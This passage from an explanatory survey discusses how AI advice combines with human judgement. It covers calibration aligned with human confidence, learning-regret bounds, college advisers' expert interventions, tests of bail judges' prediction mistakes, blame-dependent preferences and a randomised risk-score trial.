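The app is calibrated, since each of its figures equals the average chance of rain in that column. The commuter's feeling is also informative, because the average chance of rain rises from 20% to 50% to 60% down the rows. With the usual losses of 100 for a soaking and 50 for a needless umbrella, the best policy is to take the umbrella whenever the table shows 80%, for an average loss of 15. But when the app gives 50%, this policy means taking the umbrella if the feeling is medium and leaving it if the feeling is high, which no monotone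 policy allows. Under the best monotone policy, the commuter takes it in both cases, and the average loss is 18.3.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez describe the monotone decision-maker as rational. A rational agent, as the term is used here, would know the table and make the exception, but a commuter who has never seen the table has no reason to consider the exception.

The AI's confidence is *aligned* with the person's if the true chance of rain never falls when either confidence rises and the other rises or stays the same. Under perfect alignment, some monotone policy is also the best policy. If alignment is only approximate, the best monotone policy falls short of the best policy by an amount at most proportional to the misalignment.

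A developer can align an AI by calibrating it separately for each level of the person's confidence, a form of *multicalibration*. The app would first ask for the commuter's feeling and then report 20% or 80%, whichever was right for that combination. If the calibration is perfect, the app's figure already reflects the commuter's feeling, so the commuter's best policy is to act on the figure alone.

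The researchers tested whether alignment matters for real decisions using the four tasks from Vodrahalli and colleagues discussed earlier. Advised people did better than the advice alone only in the city-recognition task, where the advice was best aligned with their confidence. They did not do better in the income task, where it was worst aligned. This is weak evidence that alignment matters, because there were only four tasks and they also differed in other ways.

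### A card game that varies the alignment

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, varied alignment within a single task in an experiment. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile would be red or black. They stated their confidence, saw the AI's confidence, and could then revise. Each participant played 24 rounds, gaining a point for each right guess and losing one for each wrong guess, and earned £0.12 per point.

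Three groups of about 100 people had the same calibrated AI. The researchers varied the alignment by choosing which cards people saw. The true chance of red sometimes fell when confidence implied that it should rise. The largest such drop was 0.20 in the least aligned group, and 0.10 and 0.06 in the other two. When people's first guess was not the best one, those in the better-aligned groups ended up with the best guess more often, by at least 15 percentage points.

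That gap may have little to do with how people read confidence figures. In the least aligned group, the visible cards moved people's impressions towards the AI's figure, so the impressions and the figure tended to be wrong in the same direction. This left fewer errors for the AI's advice to correct, as Byun and Wilder's model would predict. The best possible monotone policy was also about equally accurate in every group, so the limit proved in 2023 can't explain much of the difference.

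A fourth group provides a cleaner test, because it saw cards chosen in the same way as the least aligned group, but the researchers had realigned its AI. Its final guesses were the best ones only about 2 percentage points more often than the least aligned group's, whether or not the first guess had been the best one. The evidence for an improvement was strong when people's first guess had been right and weak when it had been wrong.

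Even this gain took a lot of data. The researchers recruited 302 extra participants, excluded 42, and realigned the AI using 6,240 rounds from the remaining 260. They also used the true share of red cards in each pile, which is far more informative than one drawn card and would not be known outside an experiment. The largest misalignment still fell only from 0.20 to 0.12.

### How much experience it takes

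Experimenters can supply some of the missing knowledge by showing participants past cases, but a commuter has to collect it. Suppose the commuter wants to know what to do when the 80% alert sounds but the sky looks dry. The true chance of rain is 42%, above the threshold of 1/3. To be reasonably sure from experience that the chance exceeds the threshold, with a margin of two standard errors, the commuter needs about 120 such days. These make up 17% of all days, so collecting enough of them would take nearly two years.

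A short record can prevent the worst mistakes, because the decisions that take the most cases to settle are also those where a mistake does the least harm. Halving the distance between the true probability and the threshold roughly quadruples the number of cases needed to tell which side of the threshold the probability is on, but it also halves the loss from each mistake.

Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, study how fast anyone could learn the best policy while making decisions. They measure *regret*, the total payoff lost compared with someone who knew the best policy from the start. If the person has *H* levels of confidence, the AI has *B* levels, and there are *T* decisions, then for any way of learning there is a problem in which regret grows at least in proportion to

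$$\sqrt{H\,B\,T}.$$

The average loss per decision falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of decisions, so halving it takes four times as many. With four levels for the person and ten for the AI, there are 40 combinations to learn about separately.

Under perfect alignment, the person needs to learn only four thresholds, one for each level of their own confidence, above which to act on the AI's figure. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give a method whose regret grows no faster than

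$$\sqrt{H\,T\log T},$$

which doesn't depend on how many levels the AI uses. They tested it on data from the card game and from Vodrahalli's four tasks. It had less regret than learning each combination separately in every case except the income task, even though none of the data were perfectly aligned. The learners in these tests were computer programs with perfect memories, so people would probably need more experience.

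A developer could pool many users' records much faster than one commuter could build a record alone. But the pooled record would describe how an average user reads the sky, so it could mislead someone who reads it unusually well or badly. Records may also not apply to new subjects. When Byun and Wilder fitted a combination of human and AI forecasts on some topics and applied it to another, the results varied widely by topic. Replacing the AI with a newer model could also make an old record misleading.

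All these estimates assume that the person eventually learns the truth, whatever they decide. A commuter finds out whether it rained even after leaving the umbrella at home, but a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. If the bank always refuses when the AI predicts default, it can't learn from its own records how often those predictions are wrong. To find out, it would have to grant some loans that it expects to lose money on.

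## Testing human judgement in real programmes, where goals are unknown

Colleges, courts and hospitals often have less definite goals than a bank, which wants its loans repaid. A college may want its students to graduate, get good grades and enjoy their subject, but may not have decided how much of one goal to give up for another. Even a single goal can be ambiguous, since a student who leaves may have dropped out or moved to a college that suits them better.

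The decision can also change the outcome. Taking an umbrella has no effect on the rain, but an adviser who rearranges a student's timetable may change the student's grades. If the student then does well, the adviser may have caused the success, predicted it, or had nothing to do with it.

Some outcomes are also missing, as they are for refused loans. A judge who detains a defendant before trial never finds out whether that person would have come back to court. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. They can't solve it by assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, points out that the two groups differ if judges also act on information that isn't in the data.

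Nobody can calculate a rational benchmark without a payoff function, so researchers who study real programmes have had to ask narrower questions.

### Advisers at Georgia State University

In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman and colleagues look for signs that college advisers use knowledge an algorithm lacks. They explicitly do not assume that the advisers maximise utility.

The data come from a randomised trial that began in 2016 with 1,037 new students. Of these, 520 received intensive advising, in which specially trained advisers regularly reviewed students' degree plans and software flagged those at academic risk. The other 517 had the usual advisers. After four years, the intensively advised students' average grade was 0.16 points higher and they had earned six more credits. After six years, their graduation rate was 7% higher.

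The trial can't show how much of this was due to the software, because each adviser in the treatment group also had only about 150 students, half the university's usual number. None of the ten other institutions in the trial had a significant benefit, perhaps because many of them could not keep enough advisers.

Five advisers worked with the treatment group over the first four years and recorded 5,269 meetings. For each meeting they marked which of 20 interventions they had made, such as correcting a timetable or suggesting career counselling. They also wrote 1,888 optional comments.

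### What makes help expert

Suppose a student tells an adviser that a medical condition prevents them from walking far, and the adviser finds classes in nearby buildings. Schechtman and colleagues call such an action *expertly targeted* if it improves the student's chance of a good outcome, the adviser chose it because of something the algorithm couldn't see, and it helps this student more than it would help a student without the condition. Giving every student the same timetable isn't expertly targeted, even if it helps them.

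To state this exactly, let *A* = 1 mean that the adviser takes the action and *Y* = 1 that the outcome is good. Let *x* be the recorded facts about the student and *u* the hidden fact, which is either 0 or 1. The notation do(*A* = 1) means making the action happen, as opposed to just observing that it did. The benefit of the action is

$$g(u) = \Pr\left[Y=1 \mid \mathrm{do}(A=1), x, u\right] - \Pr\left[Y=1 \mid \mathrm{do}(A=0), x, u\right],$$

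and the three conditions are

$$g(u) > 0, \qquad \Pr\left[A=1\mid \mathrm{do}(U=u),x\right] > \Pr\left[A=1\mid \mathrm{do}(U=1-u),x\right], \qquad g(u) > g(1-u).$$

Schechtman and colleagues prove that nobody can establish these conditions from records of students' features, advisers' actions and outcomes alone. They construct two causal models that produce identical records, although only one model contains expert action. The two colleges below illustrate the idea with made-up numbers.

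| | Good grades with an ordinary timetable | Good grades with a compact timetable | Who gets a compact timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| College 1, the half who can't walk far | 40% | 60% | All of them |
| College 1, other students | 70% | 70% | None of them |
| College 2, all students | 70% | 60% | A random half |

At both colleges, 60% of students with compact timetables get good grades, compared with 70% of the rest. The advisers at College 1 are helping exactly the right students, while those at College 2 are harming students at random. A researcher who doesn't know which students have trouble walking can't tell the colleges apart.

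A weaker test is still possible. If advisers target their help expertly, their actions should normally be correlated with outcomes among students whose records look the same. Schechtman and colleagues therefore adapted the test that Alur and colleagues had used on emergency-room doctors, swapping advisers' actions between matched students. They looked for negative correlations as well as positive ones, because advisers often help students who are already in trouble.

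This test can fail to detect very good help. If the compact timetable at College 1 raised the chance of good grades from 40% to 70%, all students would do equally well and the correlation would disappear. Schechtman and colleagues reasonably assume that effects never cancel exactly, but with a few hundred students, effects that nearly cancel would be just as hard to detect.

### Five interventions that passed

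Removing incomplete records left 424 students and 3,507 meetings. Five of the 20 interventions passed the test. "Good grades" here means a term average of at least 3.5.

| Intervention | Related outcome | Students who received it did |
|---|---|---|
| Developing a degree plan | Good grades | Better |
| Asking the student to make an appointment | Good grades | Worse |
| Correcting the timetable | Good grades | Worse |
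| Discussing problems with progress towards the degree | Good grades | Worse |
| Recommending a timetable | Returning next term | Better |

These five accounted for 5,615 of the 8,385 interventions (67%) in the cleaned data, so Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two in three interventions were plausibly expert. All five passed narrowly, with p-values between 0.039 and 0.050 after correction for multiple tests. No first-year intervention was detectably related to whether students had graduated or were still enrolled after four years.

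The two-thirds figure could be too high, because an intervention can pass the test even if advisers targeted it well only some of the time, and the estimate then counts every use of it. The figure could also be too low, because a rare intervention may fail for lack of cases. Advisers recommended a timetable to most students by default, so any expertise must have been in what they recommended.

The advisers' comments suggest that they did more than pass on the software's alerts. One adviser planned courses around a student's hope of transferring to Georgia Tech. Another looked for inspiring classes for a student who was at college mainly because their father wanted it. Advisers also sometimes overruled students. One persuaded a student who wanted a break from mathematics to take the course anyway to stay on track.

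The comments also suggest that the three negative correlations are not signs of harm. Advisers gave 166 reasons for asking students to make an appointment, and 109 were low engagement, usually a missed appointment or a failure to book one. These students were probably already heading for lower grades. But a computer can easily count missed appointments, so much of this "non-algorithmic" knowledge could be added to the algorithm's data. For degree plans, the comments contained only seven reasons, too few to support a conclusion.

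Some of the correlations may have nothing to do with the advisers' judgement. Students who ask for help with next term's timetable probably intend to return, whatever the adviser says. The matching was also weak, because it used only the semester and facts recorded at enrolment, such as school grades and family finances. Schechtman and colleagues didn't have the software's past predictions. If its alerts also took account of students' college grades, an adviser who only responded to alerts could have passed the test.

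### Could any goal explain the decisions?

A researcher can consider every payoff function that a decision-maker might plausibly have, instead of avoiding payoffs. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) does this for New York City judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. The city's system asks them to consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court.

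A judge who releases someone a model rates as risky may have learned something at the hearing, or may object to detention more than the model's designers do. Rambachan therefore identifies a *systematic prediction mistake* only when no payoff function in a wide class could explain the judge's decisions, given accurate beliefs and whatever private information the judge might have.

The payoff functions can give any weight to the errors of releasing someone who then fails to appear and detaining someone who would have appeared. These weights determine a threshold for the risk of failing to appear. The judge releases people whose risk, given everything the judge knows, is below the threshold and detains people whose risk is above it. So in any group of released defendants, the share who fail to appear can't exceed the threshold, and in any group of detained defendants, the share who would have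 failed to appear can't be below it.

Suppose a judge releases some defendants with a history of missing court, and 35% of them fail to appear. The judge also detains some with clean records, of whom at most 25% would have failed to appear. No single risk threshold for detention fits both decisions, because it would have to be at least 35% to release the first group and at most 25% to detain the second. The judge could do better by detaining more of the first group and releasing more of the second, however bad detention is compared with a missed court date.

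The argument fails if the payoffs can depend on everything about a defendant. A judge could then reasonably use a threshold of 40% for people with a history of missing court and 20% for everyone else. The researcher has to say in advance which characteristics may affect the payoffs, such as age or the seriousness of the charge. The other characteristics may affect only the judge's beliefs about risk.

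The researcher also needs a limit on how many of the detained defendants would have failed to appear. Otherwise the judge might have had perfect information and detained exactly those who would have. Rambachan can get this limit from more lenient judges because New York assigns cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge sees 100 defendants of some kind and releases 90, of whom 10 fail to appear. Even if all 10 detained defendants would have failed to appear, the total is only 20. A stricter judge sees 100 similar defendants and releases 60, of whom 5 fail to appear. Then at most 15 of the 40 defendants the stricter judge detained (37.5%) would have failed to appear.

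Rambachan's 2022 working paper applies the test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases between 2008 and 2013, at least 5,000 each. It compares released defendants with high predicted risk to detained defendants with low predicted risk.

| Characteristics that may affect the payoffs | Judges whose decisions no such payoffs explain |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| Race | 24% |
| Race and age | 20% |
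| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 32% |

These figures correspond to between five and eight of the 25 judges. They are adjusted for the number of tests, and without that adjustment about half of the judges would fail. The last figure is surprising, because decisions should be easier to explain when the payoffs can depend on more characteristics. It probably arose because Rambachan ranked defendants by predicted risk separately within each set of characteristics, so the tests compared different groups.

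The published abstract reports that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic prediction mistakes. The figure is a lower bound because a judge can misjudge risk without releasing and detaining people in a clearly inconsistent order. But the test covered only 25 of the 265 judges in the sample, and the least busy judges may differ from those 25. A judge might also fail the test without misjudging risk, for example by being more reluctant to detain anyone with a sick child at home. That goal would be reasonable, but it falls outside Rambachan's class of payoff functions.

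The judges who failed responded too little to the difference in risk between the least and most risky defendants. Rambachan estimates that if an algorithm decided only these judges' least and most risky cases, the results would be at least as good as the judges' own under every weighting he considered of missed court dates against detention. If the algorithm decided all their cases, the results could be up to 25% worse under some weightings.

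Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) also studied bail decisions, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, but their result is much less favourable to judges, 90% of whom did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Performance here means the accuracy of the decisions, so a judge with different priorities could be among the 90% without making a mistake by their own standards.

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), a study of bail decisions in Harris County, Texas, describes a hand check of a sample of decisions that the structured data could not explain. Every one involved an error in the data or forms, charges from outside the county, or case details that the judge mentioned but the data left out. Rambachan's test allows for private information of this kind, but a simple comparison between judges and a model does not. The check can't show whether the details improved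 the decisions, since a judge can have a reason for a decision and still be wrong about the risk. The judges in the study also differed in how they decided, which supports testing each judge separately, as Rambachan did.

### Advice that brings blame

Advice can also change the payoffs, which so far have been unknown but fixed. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, consider a judge who is reluctant to release a defendant against an algorithm's advice for fear of the repercussions. The recommendation affects what the judge believes about the defendant, but it also makes a mistaken release worse for the judge personally.

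Suppose a caretaker decides each morning whether to cover an outdoor stage. Covering it needlessly costs the owner 50, and so does leaving it open in the rain, so covering it is better for the owner when the chance of rain is above 50%. It rains on 30% of days, and the caretaker predicts rain from the look of the sky with 70% accuracy. The owner then buys an app that issues rain alerts with 65% accuracy. Given the weather, the app's errors are independent of the caretaker's. If the stage gets wet after an alert, the owner reprimands the caretaker, who counts the reprimand as a further loss of 150.

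After an alert, the caretaker's own threshold is now much lower. If *n* is the cost of a needless precaution, *m* the cost of a missed one and *b* the blame for missing one after a warning, the threshold falls from

$$\frac{n}{n+m} = \frac{50}{100} = 50\% \qquad\text{to}\qquad \frac{n}{n+m+b} = \frac{50}{250} = 20\%.$$

When there is an alert but the sky looks dry, the chance of rain is only 25%. The owner would want the stage left open, but the caretaker covers it.

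| | Average daily cost to the owner |
|---|---|
| Caretaker without the app | 15.00 |
| Caretaker with the app and no reprimands | 11.85 |
| Caretaker with the app and reprimands | 17.50 |

If the caretaker used to cover the stage whenever the sky looked rainy, the app's complementary information value is 3.15 a day, but in practice the app costs the owner an extra 2.50 a day. The caretaker understands the alert perfectly and chooses well given the reprimands. A measure based only on information misses the problem because it holds the payoff function fixed, when here that function depends on the signal. Ignoring the alert wouldn't help the caretaker either, because the owner will still remember it.

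McLaughlin and Spiess prove that the more people are blamed for mistakes they make by going against a recommendation, the more often they follow recommendations and the worse the results are for whoever bears the actual consequences. In some situations, any recommendation is worse than none.

Doctors and judges expect more blame for some errors than for others. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test may annoy an insurer, but one who skips a recommended test and misses a disease may face a lawsuit. A judge who detains a harmless person is unlikely to be criticised, because nobody sees how that person would have behaved if released. These missing outcomes, which also cause problems for researchers, give judges a reason to favour detention.

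People may react this way without any threat of punishment. McLaughlin and Spiess show that the same pattern follows if people treat the recommended action as a reference point and feel losses relative to it more strongly than gains. Prospect theory, a leading psychological account of choice, suggests that they do. Their paper is theoretical, but McLaughlin and Spiess cite Albright's study of real bail decisions, which found that recommendations change how judges weigh risks.

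Fear of blame could in principle distort the results of Rambachan's test too. If an algorithm flags people with a history of missed court dates, and judges fear being blamed for releasing flagged people, that history affects the judges' payoffs as well as their beliefs. But this is unlikely to explain his New York results, because fear of blame should make judges respond too strongly to predicted risk, and he found that they responded too weakly.

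The simplest remedy for the caretaker is for the owner to stop the reprimands. When a designer can't change how people assign blame, McLaughlin and Spiess suggest cutting back on the recommendation that people follow too readily, or giving none when the algorithm is unsure. If people aren't blamed for decisions they make without a recommendation, some rule for when to withhold recommendations will always do at least as well as both the person alone and the algorithm alone. To find that rule, the designer would need to know what the person knows and how much they fear blame. Replacing recommendations with risk scores may not help, because a doctor can take a high score as an instruction to order the test.

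### A randomised trial of a risk score

An experiment that gives advice in some real cases and withholds it in others measures the full effect of that advice, including any effect on people's fears. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a promise to return or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on age and nine facts about criminal history, comes with a recommendation for one or the other. The judge saw the score and recommendation in a random half of cases.

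Nobody can observe how people given bail would have behaved without it. The total number of mistakes in each group is therefore unknown, but the difference between the groups can still be measured. Suppose each group has 1,000 cases, with these results.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released without bail and behaved well | 550 | 570 |
| Released without bail and misbehaved | 150 | 160 |
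| Given bail | 300 | 270 |

Random assignment means that about the same number of people in each group would behave well if released without bail. Whatever that number is, 20 more of them were released when the judge had the score, so 20 fewer must have received bail needlessly. The score also led to 10 more releases of people who misbehaved. If a needless bail decision is *ℓ* times as bad as a release that ends in misconduct, the score changes the total loss by

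$$10 - 20\,\ell,$$

so it improves decisions if *ℓ* is greater than 1/2. The researchers don't need to know the county's true payoff function. They can report which values of *ℓ* favour the advice and let readers apply their own.

The calculation assumes that the arrested person doesn't know whether the judge saw the score, since knowing might change how they behave. It also assumes that a score in one case doesn't influence the judge's decision in the next. To make the second assumption more plausible, Ben-Michael and colleagues used only the 1,891 cases that were first arrests.

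The judge agreed with the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without seeing it and in 75.5% when it was available. The judge gave bail to about 25% of people in both groups. The score had no statistically significant effect on either kind of mistake, whether the researchers counted missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes as misconduct. The trial can't show whether the judge agreed more often because the score changed the judge's beliefs or because the judge was reluctant to deviate from the recommendation.

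The researchers also asked what would happen if the recommendation replaced the judge. No group in the trial had its cases decided that way, so the data give only a range of possible answers. When the two disagreed, the recommendation was usually harsher. If only missed court dates count as misconduct, the judge alone was better when a needless bail decision is considered at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date. For violent crime, the threshold was 0.35 times as bad as a violent crime. Below these thresholds, it is unclear which was better. The recommendation alone was not clearly better at any value between 0.01 and 100.

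Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for cases where showing the judge the score would help. The best rule they found was to show it only for people with high scores on every kind of risk, which would reduce the judge's error rate by about one percentage point. They present all these results as an illustration of the method, because the data cover only about 40% of the cases in the trial.

Their definition of a mistake counts bail as correct for anyone who would have misbehaved if released without it, even if that person would have paid the bail and misbehaved anyway. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), distinguishes misconduct that a stricter decision would prevent from misconduct that would happen regardless, although this requires stronger assumptions. It also found that the score had little overall effect on the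 judge's decisions. The recommendations appeared too severe unless the county considers missed court dates and new crimes serious enough. The formula that turns the risk scores into a recommendation already depends on how much misconduct a county will tolerate, so whoever set that tolerance had in effect chosen part of a payoff function.
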